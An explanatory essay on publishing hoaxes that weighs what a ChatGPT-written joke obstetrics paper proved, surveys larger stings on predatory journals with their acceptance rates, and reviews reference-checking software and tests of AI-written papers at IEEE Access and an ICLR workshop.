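The invitations are the best evidence that the paper fooled anyone, but they are weak evidence. The *International Journal of Clinical Obstetrics and Gynaecology* and the *Obstetrics & Gynecology International Journal* both told Chiago that his contribution would enrich their next issue. Neither journal needed to have read his work to say that, just as Henry Jackson hadn't needed to read Diago's. The conference manager's claim that the paper was "pertinent" could have come from a keyword match on "obstetrics".

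WHSLA's librarians knew about the hoax before they posted Elicit's summary. No doctor, student or researcher has come forward to say they relied on the paper, and there are no reports of another article citing it, though one still could. One commenter under Diago's post claimed to have published hoax papers under their pets' names and said one of the papers had since been cited.

Diago also explained the hoax about two months after publication, which left the paper little time to mislead anyone unnoticed. Bixonimania circulated for about two years before *Nature* exposed it to a wide audience in April 2026. People who search for the title of Diago's paper now have a good chance of finding his explanation next to it. But WHSLA posted Elicit's summary three days after that explanation appeared, and the summary included no warning.

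## What one hoax can prove, and whether the deception was justified

The emails Diago released show that the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published one paper without effective review. The review letter asked only for minor changes.

A sting proves this much only if the paper deserved rejection, which people have disputed in more famous cases. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article full of nonsensical physics in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, and immediately revealed the hoax elsewhere, as Barbeitas recounts in *Hoaxes, Thought Experiments & Science Sleuths*. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in *Sokal's Hoax* (1996) that he could not at first tell from press reports what it proved. He imagined a trade-union economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage that the economist believes are false. The magazine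 might print them, and they might still be good arguments.

Florence Ashley, then a law student at McGill University, raised a similar objection to a later project in which Peter Boghossian, Helen Pluckrose and James Lindsay sent hoax papers to gender studies and other journals. Ashley argued in *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval*, published in University Affairs, that several of the supposedly absurd theses were defensible, so their acceptance mainly revealed the hoaxers' own opinions. Diago's paper avoids this problem because readers don't need to share his politics or taste to see that it is worthless.

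### Why one acceptance gives no rate

One acceptance in one attempt is compatible with almost any acceptance rate. Even if journals of this kind accepted only one such paper in 20, Diago's could have been that one. He also chose this journal because of its misdirected invitation rather than at random, and a journal that sends such invitations is probably more likely than most to skip review.

Hoaxers also have little reason to write about their failures. One commenter on Diago's post claimed to have published papers under their pets' names, and mentioned only in passing that MDPI, a large open-access publisher, had rejected their work. If ten academics had tried Diago's trick that autumn and nine had failed, the public would probably have heard only about Diago.

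Another commenter on Retraction Watch wrote that a rejection would by now be the real news. This is a good point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is 90% sure beforehand that the journal does not review papers, and suppose journals without review accept 95% of nonsensical papers while journals with review accept 5%. The acceptance of Diago's paper then raises the reader's confidence from 90% to just over 99%, whereas a rejection would have cut it to about 32%.

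The same commenter thought the emails might still reveal something about how these operations work. The emails are the most valuable part of the case because they show a "peer review assistant" demanding payment before the author had revised anything, which counting acceptances at hundreds of journals would not show.

Some earlier hoaxers drew modest conclusions from their results. Sokal wrote that not much followed from the publication of his parody, except that one journal's editors had failed to do their job. In 2017 the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic persuaded three journals to accept a paper with a Star Wars theme. According to Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017), the blogger called this a reminder that some journals have no meaningful peer review, but denied that it proved scientific publishing was "hopelessly broken".

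### Three stronger claims

Even one paper is stronger evidence than it might seem that the obstetrics journal reviews nothing at all, because staff had several separate chances to stop it. If four independent checks each caught nine nonsensical papers out of ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. The checks were probably not independent, since the same few people may have handled all of them, but a single brief lapse is still an unlikely explanation. The neighbouring article that carried Diago's title also suggests that the carelessness went beyond his paper.

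However, a single rejection on scientific grounds would refute the claim, and nobody outside the journal seems to know whether it has ever issued one. A reader found plausible references in its other articles, but these don't prove that anyone reviewed the articles, because authors can choose sensible references without a reviewer's help.

The claim that all such journals behave alike has much weaker support, since Diago tested only one and had no comparison group. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, made a similar criticism of a much larger sting that the journalist John Bohannon ran for *Science* in 2013. COPE pointed out that Bohannon had tested only journals that called themselves open access, so his results could not show whether their business model was to blame. Diago's hoax can't show that either. The pet owner claimed that one of their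 fakes had appeared in a subscription journal. Koerber (2023), in *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox*, argues that hoaxes make it harder to separate predatory journals clearly from the rest.

The third claim is that the hoax worked because of AI, which the OECD entry implies by blaming the harm on the misuse of ChatGPT. Testing this would require sending the same journal nonsense written by a person. Nobody has reported doing so, but three journals took the Star Wars paper five years before ChatGPT came out. So Diago seems right when he says he did not need AI to expose these journals.

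AI-written fakes are easy to produce, so they could still matter a great deal if many people submitted them. That effect would appear in the number of submissions, which can't be measured from one paper. AI might also make more difference at journals that check submissions, because a fake has to look plausible there.

### Lying to a journal

The lies a hoax requires are harder to justify when it adds less to what people already know. Diago gave a false name and a nonexistent department, reported an experiment that never happened, and sent a forged receipt. He admitted to Elhuyar that the joke was based on deception and even on revenge.

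A commenter who claimed to be an editor and to lecture on research integrity told Diago to "prove it ethically". The commenter also asked about legal action and threatened to send Diago's name to publishers so they could blacklist him. Diago told the commenter to go ahead, as long as the blog post was included.

Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib develop the objection more fully in *Questioning the ethics of John Bohannon's hoaxes and stings* (2016). They complain that Bohannon made false declarations when he submitted his papers, wasted editors' time and never apologised. They think a scientist who did the same to a big commercial publisher could expect severe punishment, such as a publishing ban, and they see no reason to treat journalists differently. They also worry that praise for Bohannon will encourage copycats, and that people will pass off real fraud as a sting.

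The worry about cover is hard to dismiss, because a hoax and a fraud look the same when submitted to a journal. Barbeitas distinguishes them by motive, since a fraudulent author wants to benefit from the publication and a hoaxer usually wants to expose the journal. Disclosure is easier to check than motive. Diago disclosed the hoax under his own name and took no credit for the paper. The pet owner, by contrast, described fakes that were still in journals, and the only warning about them was someone else's comment on PubPeer, a website where anyone can discuss published papers.

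*Sting operations in biomedical publishing violate truthfulness and undermine trust in research* (2025) rejects stings on principle. It argues that researchers who lie to journals make themselves untrustworthy whatever their purpose, and that relying on anonymity makes stings at least as bad as fake research. The objection to anonymity applies only weakly to Diago, who did not stay anonymous. The paper recommends "critical scholarship" as an honest way to expose fake research.

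Open criticism of published papers deceives nobody and should usually come first, but it seldom reveals how a journal handled a paper. Critics need the emails between the journal and the author to see that. A genuine author could release those emails without lying to anyone, but a competent paper would be a much weaker test of the journal.

Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib accept that deception can be justified as a last resort. They give the example of *Science* reporters who posed as graduate students to investigate agencies in China that sold authorship of papers. Diago can argue that he had few other ways to see how the journal handled nonsense, but not that the public badly needed the answer, since COPE had already remarked in 2013 that the existence of such journals was "of course not news".

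His defenders reply that the people he deceived did not deserve better. One commenter told the self-described editor that "no editor wasted time here" because scammers ran the whole operation. This is plausible for the untraceable people who emailed Diago, but real academics can be attached to a journal without knowing what it accepts. After an earlier hoax at a journal published by Bentham, the editor-in-chief, Parmanto, resigned and said he had never seen the accepted manuscript, according to The Scientist's *Editors quit after fake paper flap*. The hoax embarrassed him, but he also learned from it what others were doing under his editorship.

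The obstetrics journal itself has little reason to complain about the deception. It solicited the paper, and its staff seem to have put more effort into collecting the fee than into reading the manuscript.

### What readers were owed

Readers have a better complaint, because Diago left them a false clinical finding with no retraction or warning attached. He could argue that the absurdity was obvious to anyone who opened the paper, but some people who should read papers closely do not.

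An editor once brought COPE a case about a satirical randomised trial. The text contained several obvious clues that it was satire, and the acknowledgements said so outright. Researchers still included it in a systematic review, a study meant to gather all the reliable evidence on a question, and used its invented data in a table. The editor of the journal that published the review demanded that the satirists apologise and retract their paper.

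COPE's advisers found no grounds for retraction and blamed the researchers for not reading the article properly. They added that journals must label satire clearly, and one suggestion was to label the metadata too, so that software could filter out satire. This supports Diago only in part, because the satirists' journal knew what it was publishing and the article included a statement that it was satire. Diago mentions jokes in his manuscript but doesn't mention a statement of that kind.

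Absurdity is also an unreliable sign that a paper is a hoax or parody. In 2024 the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* published a letter about neurosurgery on Saturn, which its authors meant as a parody of problems that surgeons face on Earth. Barbeitas reports that readers demanded an explanation on PubPeer. One of them, Nicholas Brown, pointed out that journals rarely publish satire but regularly publish apparently serious articles with ideas almost as bizarre.

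Some commenters saw a benefit in having the fake in circulation. One compared it to a radiotracer, a substance doctors follow through the body, because a known fake can show where fake papers get through. The paper did this to some extent when readers found it in OpenAlex and Elicit. Unlike a radiotracer, though, a published paper doesn't decay and stays until someone removes it.

Stings may also damage trust in journals that do their job. COPE feared that press coverage of Bohannon's sting would cast doubt on the whole industry. Siebert and Schreven (2019) found in *Protean Uses of Trust* that trust was the key issue when British biomedical scientists judged hoaxes. The danger is greatest when people treat one journal as typical of all, which Diago's evidence doesn't justify.

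### Safeguards

Diago does not mention asking an ethics committee for approval. The review board at Portland State University, where Boghossian taught philosophy, found that he had committed misconduct by experimenting on editors and reviewers without its permission, Inside Higher Ed reported. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, asked experts on human research about the case. In *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct* (2019), he reports that most thought Boghossian had needed approval, but that most boards would have granted it and let him proceed without the editors' consent.

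According to Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), which gives the hoaxers' side, the Portland board counted the project as research because it was a "systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". That is an American definition and does not bind a Spanish university. Diago's hoax hardly fits it anyway, since he sent one joke paper to one journal. That small scale is the hoax's main weakness as evidence, but it might also have exempted it from ethics review.

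An ethics board could still have been useful. Ashley argues that these boards improve a project's design as well as protecting its subjects, and a board would probably have asked Diago what he planned to do if the journal published the paper.

Bohannon withdrew his papers before publication. Diago could have done the same after the final acceptance, when he already had his evidence about the review. He would not have learned whether the journal would publish without payment, but he spoiled that part of the test anyway by sending a fake receipt. The receipt is the hardest of his deceptions to defend, because it gave him no evidence about peer review and made the later events harder to interpret.

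He could also have asked the journal to retract the article once he found it online, but he did not. Such a request can work, since two of the three journals that accepted the Star Wars paper appeared to have removed it within two days of Neuroskeptic's announcement.

COPE's guidance supports retracting Diago's paper. Its 2025 guidelines recommend retraction for deception, fictitious authorship and undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists fabricated findings as another ground. Diago's paper meets most of these criteria. Under the guidelines, journals should publish retraction notices as soon as possible and make them free to read.

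It is less clear whether Diago broke COPE's rules by submitting the hoax paper, as the self-described editor suspected. Teixeira da Silva (2021), in *Assessing the Ethics of Stings*, found that COPE, ICMJE and the Council of Science Editors had no clauses specifically about stings, although several of their rules treat false content in a paper as unethical. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2022) were still criticising the omission. COPE did not condemn Bohannon in its 2013 response, and it offered advice to member journals that had to retract his paper.

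Diago could not make the journal publish a notice, but he could have ended the manuscript with a line stating that the study was fictional. That line would have given the journal another fair chance to catch the hoax and warned anyone who opened the paper later. Software might still have repeated the findings, as happened with bixonimania. A warning in the article's metadata would be easier for software to act on, but the publisher would have to add it.

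## Fake papers sent to many journals

Diago made only one attempt, but others have sent worthless papers to dozens or hundreds of journals and counted how many accepted them. Some did this long before ChatGPT existed, and many editors accepted the papers then too.

### Computer-generated papers before ChatGPT

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, graduate students at MIT, wrote a program that generates random computer-science papers. According to their web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, the program uses a hand-written grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of stock phrases and technical terms. It also makes the graphs and references. The students wanted to "maximize amusement, rather than coherence", and the papers are grammatical but meaningless.

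They submitted two of these papers to a conference they suspected of low standards. The organisers accepted one, *Rooter*, and rejected the other, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. The organisers accepted *Rooter* as a "non-reviewed paper", so they did not claim that anyone had checked it.

In 2009, Phil Davis and a colleague sent a computer-generated manuscript to Bentham's *Open Information Science Journal*, which accepted it on condition that they first paid $800, as Shen and Björk (2015) recount in *‘Predatory’ open access*. The hoax led Parmanto to resign as editor-in-chief. Much better-known organisations also published SCIgen papers. In 2013, the publisher Springer and the engineering society IEEE removed more than 120 of them from their websites, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*.

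### Bohannon's cancer paper

The journalist John Bohannon was the first to test journals on a large scale. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013) describes how he sent a fake cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, one per publisher, between January and August 2013. In his template, a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and a computer program changed the molecule, the lichen and the type of cell for each journal. The science stayed the same, so he could compare the journals' answers without sending them identical texts.

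Bohannon's paper was much less absurd than Diago's. Bohannon wrote that larger doses had larger effects, but his graph showed the same effect at every dose. In his made-up experiment, the treated cells also received alcohol along with the molecule, while the untreated cells received no alcohol. Alcohol kills cells, so it could explain the whole result. Two groups of biologists at Harvard checked that a competent reviewer would catch these mistakes. They also helped him make the data duller, because the data in early drafts was strange enough to look like a possible discovery.

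By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of the decisions were acceptances. Another 20 journals said they were still reviewing it, and the websites of the other 29 appeared to be abandoned. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew reviewer comments on any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 despite the comments.

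Publishers on Beall's list accepted the paper in 82% of their decisions and rejected it in the rest, so his list was a fairly good guide. Surprisingly, publishers in the DOAJ, a vetted list, accepted it in 45% of theirs. Journals published by Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage also accepted the paper, and the Sage journal sent an invoice for $3,100. Its editor, Malcolm Lader, told Bohannon that the journal could still have rejected the paper during technical editing. Nobody can check this, because Bohannon withdrew the paper after every acceptance.

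Hackett, Moulton and Raff wrote *Passing the test* (2013) on behalf of *Biology Open*, one of the journals that rejected Bohannon's fake paper. They were pleased with the result but, like COPE, pointed out that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals for comparison. Many of the stings that followed were smaller and even less useful for estimating how often journals accept fake papers. By 2017 there were too many for Retraction Watch to cover them all.

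### Recycled papers

*Stress testing journals* (Cobey, Rice and colleagues, 2020) compared how three groups of journals handled the same submission. In May 2018 the team sent an article that some of its members had already published in *Nature* to 602 biomedical journals: 201 presumed predatory journals, 199 other open-access journals and 202 that relied mainly on subscriptions. About half received a Word manuscript. The rest received the article in *Nature*'s own page design, which should have shown immediately that it had already been published. An ethics board had approved the deception, and *Nature* had agreed to the use of the article.

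About a month later, only four journals had accepted the article, all of them presumed predatory. Of the other presumed predatory journals, 41 had rejected it, one had asked for a revision and 155 had not replied. None of the subscription journals or other open-access journals accepted the article, which was already in print, but 12 asked for revisions.

Cobey and colleagues conclude that predatory journals accepted their article far less often than Bohannon's, at under 9% against 69%. But the 69% is the share of all Bohannon's submissions to publishers that were only on Beall's list, whereas the 9% leaves out journals that did not reply. Measured the same way, Bohannon's acceptance rate is still far higher, at 69% against 2% of submissions, or 82% against 9% of decisions.

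Cobey and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this large gap. Predatory journals may be wary of reprinting text that belongs to a large publisher, which could sue them, or the journals may have improved. The article itself is another likely reason. It criticised predatory journals and arrived under the real name of David Moher, a prominent researcher on the subject and one of the people behind the Ottawa definition, so anyone at such a journal who read the first page had good reason not to accept it.

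A Spanish and Portuguese team also recycled a published article but got the opposite result. In *Impact in the communication area of allegedly fraudulent journals' call for papers*, Segarra-Saavedra, Túñez-López and Custódio-Frazão-Nogueira (2020) started from 98 invitations emailed to communication researchers at four Spanish universities in early 2020. They answered 38, choosing journals that seemed likely to consider their topic. They took an article one of them had published in Spanish, shuffled its paragraphs and translated it with DeepL without correcting the output. The tables and notes stayed in Spanish.

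Twenty journals replied and 16 accepted the article, on average in less than a week. Three took one day. None rejected it, and none of the 16 asked for changes. One sent back marks out of ten, including an 8 for originality. Another ran the text through plagiarism software, which matched 22% of it to the original article, then accepted it and attached the report. The average fee was $245, but a few expensive journals raised the average considerably, and nine of the 15 journals that charged in dollars asked for $150 or less.

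The Spanish study is closer to Diago's case than the others are, because the journals had asked for the papers. It also shares a weakness with that case, since the team picked the invitations it thought most promising.

### Five ChatGPT papers at 256 journals

Burgiss and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran the first of the two large tests with AI-written papers. From the May 2023 version of the Kscien list of suspected predatory publishers, they selected those that covered computing, engineering or related subjects. They made 256 submissions, to no more than three journals per publisher, using invented identities with plausible American names and addresses.

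They produced five conference-length papers by prompting ChatGPT repeatedly, moving from version 3.5 to version 4. One claimed to improve bubble sort, a slow sorting method that beginners learn and professionals seldom use. Others covered fraud detection, prompt writing, randomised fake identities and a system for reminding employees to clock in. The team wanted papers that might fool a novice but not someone with a degree in the field. The texts rambled, reported impossibly good results and contained obvious errors in grammar and formatting. ChatGPT invented all the references at the researchers' request and warned them to replace these with real ones.

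Of the 256 journals, 141 sent at least one email. Of these, 55 accepted the paper, 10 rejected it and 76 never announced a decision. The other 115 sent nothing. One of the 10 rejections was for plagiarism, even though ChatGPT had just written the text. Three other journals checked for plagiarism and found that only 2% or 3% of the text matched existing work. Free online detectors rated the papers 87% to 99% likely to be AI-generated, so a journal screening for AI could have flagged them.

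The paper's breakdown of acceptances by route does not match its total of 55. It gives 21 for submissions by email and 37 for submissions through websites, which makes 58. The difference is too small to matter, since 58 acceptances would raise the share of submissions accepted from 21% to 23% and leave the share of decisions that were acceptances at 85%.

Forty-two journals immediately asked for between $30 and $2,599, whether or not they had accepted the paper. The average was $618 for journals that had accepted it and $283 for those that had rejected it or not decided. Several offered discounts of 40% to 94% when the supposed author did not pay. A journal that will take 6% of its original price probably spends very little on each paper, as one would expect if nobody reviews or edits it.

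One journal, the *Journal of Robotics and Automation Research*, published the bubble-sort paper without payment and without writing to the author first. Diago's paper was also published without payment, but he had sent a forged receipt that someone may have believed. The Virginia Tech team sent no receipt, so at least one journal will publish a paper without believing it has been paid.

For ethical reasons, the team sent no papers to reputable journals, so the results cannot show how much worse the suspected journals are than others. Still, a reputable journal would have had little excuse for accepting these papers.

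### Student essays and ChatGPT case studies

Daniel Stockemer and Farah Fakri, of the University of Ottawa, tested human-written and AI-written texts in a 2026 study published in *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Stockemer edits a political science journal, according to IPSA's *Predatory Publishing Questionnaire*, and is one of the three creators of the Predation Index. Stockemer and Fakri picked 144 potentially predatory journals from spam emails, Beall's list and a specialist database, as Pędłowski (2026) reports in *Revistas predatórias abrem as porteiras para artigos feitos por ChatGPT*.

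They sent essays that undergraduates had written for their courses, mostly in the early years of their degrees, to 76 of the journals. The essays contained no original research. Of the 51 journals that reached a decision, 39 accepted the essay, one published it immediately and 11 rejected it. An essay on the debt crisis in poorer countries ended up in a journal of clinical and medical images, whose editors could have rejected it for its subject after reading only the title.

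The other 68 journals each received one of ten engineering case studies written by ChatGPT. The texts were about 800 words long and contained technical inconsistencies and references to works that do not exist. Forty-six journals accepted the submission, four rejected it and 18 never replied. In one case, Stockemer and Fakri falsely declared that they had not used AI. The journal accepted the text and told them that it had passed the plagiarism test, which does not check whether references exist.

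### Counting the journals that never answered

Acceptance rates differ greatly depending on the denominator, so the table gives acceptances as a share of all submissions and as a share of decisions (acceptances plus rejections). The count for Stockemer and Fakri's essays includes the one that a journal published at once.

| Study and text | Submissions | Accepted | Rejected | Share of submissions | Share of decisions |
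|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohannon in Science, flawed cancer paper | 304 | 157 | 98 | 52% | 62% |
| Cobey and colleagues, reused *Nature* article, predatory journals only | 201 | 4 | 41 | 2% | 9% |
| Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues, shuffled and translated article | 38 | 16 | 0 | 42% | 100% |
| Burgiss and colleagues, ChatGPT papers | 256 | 55 | 10 | 21% | 85% |
| Stockemer and Fakri, student essays | 76 | 40 | 11 | 53% | 78% |
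| Stockemer and Fakri, ChatGPT case studies | 68 | 46 | 4 | 68% | 92% |

Of the 256 suspected journals that were sent a ChatGPT paper, 55 accepted it, ten rejected it and most never answered. The acceptance rate was therefore about 21% of submissions but 85% of decisions. The first figure is the better guide to what will happen to a bad paper sent to a journal on the list, while the second comes closer to measuring whether the journals that are still working check what they receive.

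Silence should not be counted as rejection, because many of the journals that didn't reply may no longer exist. Lists of predatory journals go out of date quickly. Bohannon found 29 abandoned websites among his 304 targets. During the six months of the Virginia Tech experiment, 38 of the suspected publishers' web addresses stopped leading to a publisher, and 11 of those led to gambling content instead.

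Defunct journals cannot explain all of the missing replies, though. The Spanish team wrote only to journals that had just emailed asking for papers, and 18 of the 38 did not reply. Some may have lost track of the submission, since the team noticed that a single journal would write from several addresses. Others may have read the article and rejected it without replying. Cobey and colleagues suggest that editors who became suspicious might have chosen not to respond.

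Cobey and colleagues stopped counting 32 days after their last submission, whereas Bohannon's acceptances took 40 days on average. Given more time, a few of the 155 predatory journals that had not replied might have accepted the *Nature* article, although the journals in the Spanish study needed only a fraction of those 32 days to accept a paper.

The Virginia Tech researchers caused some of the indecision themselves, because they collected the journals' emails but never answered them. Sixty-one journals had asked the author to do something other than pay, and they had no reason to announce a decision while they waited for an answer. The team takes these requests as a sign of at least basic review, but a journal can ask an author to fill in a form without having read the paper. Bohannon did answer, and sent back superficially revised papers when journals asked for changes. This probably explains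 much of the difference between his 69% acceptance rate at publishers only on Beall's list and the 21% at Virginia Tech.

The acceptance rate in the Virginia Tech study could be anywhere from 21%, if every undecided journal would have rejected the paper, to 96%, if every one would have accepted it. That range is too wide to be of much use. The same calculation for Stockemer and Fakri's AI texts gives 68% to 94%, so most of the journals they chose would accept such a text regardless of what the undecided ones would have done. This makes their study the stronger evidence, despite being much smaller.

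None of these percentages applies to predatory journals in general, because the researchers chose journals in different ways and no complete list exists to sample from at random. Most of the studies also ended once a journal accepted the paper. A journal might still reject an accepted paper before publishing it, as Lader said his would, but the journals that published papers by Diago and the Virginia Tech team did not.

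### Whether AI changed the outcome

Stockemer and Fakri's study is the only one of these that compares human-written and AI-written texts. Of the submissions they decided on, the journals accepted 78% of the student essays and 92% of the ChatGPT texts. The difference might mean that the ChatGPT texts were better than the student essays, or at least that editors liked them more.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Each journal received only one kind of text. The ChatGPT texts were all about engineering, while the essays came from courses that covered subjects such as the debt crisis, and engineering journals may be less selective. A short case study also looks more like a journal article than a first-year essay does, regardless of who wrote it. The numbers are also small enough that a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten if journals treated both kinds of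 text alike.

Comparisons across studies don't show a large effect either. In 2013, publishers on Beall's list accepted Bohannon's paper in 82% of their decisions, when he had to write the template himself. A decade later, journals on a successor to that list accepted the Virginia Tech team's ChatGPT papers in 85% of theirs. The close match is partly luck, since the two teams worked in different fields and the lists had changed. But if chatbots had made it much easier to get nonsense into these journals, the difference would probably be bigger. However, the acceptance rate had little room to rise, because it was already about four in five.

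AI may help a fake paper get past plagiarism checks, which some suspected journals run. Of the 46 presumed predatory journals that answered Cobey and colleagues, 21 rejected the reused *Nature* article at once over ethical concerns such as plagiarism or duplicate publication. Text from ChatGPT avoids this problem, but so did SCIgen's random sentences in 2005, and machine translation seems to have hidden most of the copying in the Spanish team's article. The only journal known to have found some of the copying in that article accepted it anyway.

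### What AI makes cheaper

AI clearly reduces the work of producing a paper. Bohannon's sting took ten months, and he needed a database of molecules and lichens, a program to combine them and advice from two groups of biologists. To make the English read like a non-native speaker's, he translated the paper into French and back with Google Translate, then corrected the worst mistakes. ChatGPT wrote Diago's six pages in a few minutes. SCIgen was even faster once it existed, but it could only write about computer science, and anyone who knew the subject would see from one paragraph that the text was gibberish.

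Saving this effort makes little difference at journals that accept almost anything. The Spanish team needed only one old article for 38 journals, and Stockemer and Fakri needed ten short texts for 68. An author who wants a worthless publication has never had to work hard on the writing, and ChatGPT does not reduce the main expense, which is the fee.

Papers that take little effort to write are a bigger problem for journals that read their submissions, because editors have to spend time on every plausible fake. Anna Wexler, a journal editor who works at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that it was "a little bit depressing" to see colleagues submit AI-written articles (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026).

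In *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, the economic historian Mark Koyama (2026) describes a fake paper submitted to *Explorations in Economic History*. It was about whether the growth of the textile industry won votes for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. The question was sensible and the statistical method looked proper. Koyama was about to send the paper to specialists for review when he began to wonder whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections that year, which it had not. He gave the paper to the AI model Claude, which found that every regression controlled for the distance to Petrograd and the share of Slavic-language speakers, because the paper was really about the Russian elections of 1917 with the country changed.

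## AI-written papers tested at venues that check submissions

Koyama caught the Ottoman paper because he wondered about a date. In 2026 the journalist Benjamin Skuse arranged a more deliberate test at *IEEE Access*. This open-access journal charges its authors, as Diago's did, but uses staff and software to check submissions. Skuse described the test in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that October, and the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) summarised the results in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*.

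### Two papers at *IEEE Access*

Skuse chose a subject he knew, optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that keep their shape as they travel. For the first paper, he had the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write the abstract, methods, figures and references piece by piece. The paper described a study that never took place. Unlike Diago, he first got permission from IEEE and from Jenny Mahoney, an editor at the journal.

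Mahoney ran the manuscript through two screening tools. The STM Integrity Hub, which a publishers' association runs, flagged 12 references as fabricated, and a tool from Molecular Connections could not verify 24. The two lists may well overlap, so adding the counts could count some references twice. A reference that a tool cannot verify is also not necessarily fabricated, since a real but obscure conference paper may be missing from the database the tool searches. Even so, either count would prompt an editor to check the manuscript more closely.

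The physics paper was harder to dismiss. Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher at Roma Tre University who had worked with Skuse before, thought it looked professional, though he found too many abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physical claims.

For the second paper, Skuse gave a similar topic to FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma. FARS proposed a study, ran the computations and wrote them up. Skuse then deleted the disclosure that an automated system had produced the paper and put his own name on it, although *IEEE Access* requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and code. Mahoney found no fabricated references this time. She said the journal would still have rejected the paper because it cited so many preprints. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the tools had missed.

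*IEEE Access* published neither paper and sent neither to reviewers, so the test shows what one editor and her software can catch, but not how well the journal's peer review works. Mahoney also knew about the test, and an editor with a queue of real submissions might not have studied the figures so closely.

The developers of FARS could easily get round her objection to preprints by telling the system to prefer papers that have passed review. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it looks for open-access papers and public code when it plans a study, which probably explains why it cites so many preprints. The faulty figures, which a person had to spot, are the more serious finding.

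### How software checks references

The check that caught Skuse's first paper uses software to split each reference into authors, title, journal, year and DOI, search databases such as Crossref's for a matching record, and compare the details. If the software finds no match, it flags the reference for a person to look at.

The software has to compare every detail of a reference, because fabricated references are often partly real. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found one with the title of a real article, authors called John Doe and Jane Smith, and an identifier that led to a different article. References that only resemble a real work are harder to judge. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited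 him, but he did not recognise the work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A program could classify such a reference as either a fabrication or a sloppy citation of the preprint.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a check of more than 125 million references in biomedical papers. He told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because his team had to tell fabricated references from real ones with typing errors or shortened titles. A language model did some of the early screening, and independent human reviewers checked the results. Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%.

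A journal has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references, about a third of honest papers with 40 references would have at least one flagged. An editor should therefore ask the author about a single missing reference before rejecting the paper, though twelve missing references are unlikely to all be false alarms.

Topaz took up the subject after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. He missed it when he checked his references, but an editor at the journal queried it. Invented references often carry the names of real, well-known researchers, fit the topic and have plausible dates, so he thinks ordinary peer review will often miss them. He wants journals to run automated checks before review begins, according to 林. Fortune (2026) reported that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one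 of the main machine learning conferences, has hired GPTZero to look for fabricated citations in its submissions.

Diago's paper would have failed this check at submission because of its made-up journals and joke surnames. A second check after the revision would have caught the names he added then.

Reference-checking software confirms that a cited work exists, but it does not normally check that the work supports the sentence citing it or that the rest of the paper makes sense. It would have passed Diago's article about pregnant women who crave prime numbers if he had cited real obstetrics papers, which he could have done in an afternoon.

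### When the references are real

FARS does much of this checking itself. It first reads existing work and proposes a hypothesis, which a separate AI agent accepts, rejects or sends back. It then turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, runs them and saves the code and results. Before drafting the paper, it links each main claim to a saved result. After drafting, it checks the citations and compares the paper's numbers with the saved files.

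*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of the same name as fully autonomous. The system does even better on references. Nam and colleagues checked all 1,814 references in its papers and found none that were invented. A journal that relied on a reference check would find nothing wrong with these papers. The check catches authors who use a chatbot carelessly, and it will catch fewer of them as more writing software looks up references before citing them.

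These systems are also cheap. In its first public run, FARS wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. That is well under half the fee the obstetrics journal requested to publish Diago's paper.

### A blind test at a workshop

The best-known test of AI-written papers under normal review took place at a workshop of ICLR 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers that its system, the AI Scientist, had written from title to references. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones. According to R&D World, three of the 43 submissions were AI-written.

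One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means weak accept and 7 means accept. It reported obstacles to improving how well neural networks generalise, or handle cases unlike those in their training. Lu, Lu and colleagues write in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted the paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The workshop rejected the other two, on mislabelled training data and pest detection (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025).

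According to Sakana AI, nobody edited the papers, and the successful one scored higher than 55% of those written by people. With 40 human submissions, that would be about 22 papers.

The workshop's acceptance of one AI paper out of three is little better than Diago's single acceptance for estimating how often such papers get in. But unlike Diago's test, this one allowed a comparison, since the workshop judged human papers alongside the AI ones and rejected two of the AI papers. Its acceptance of the third is therefore evidence about that paper, which acceptance by a journal that accepts everything would not be.

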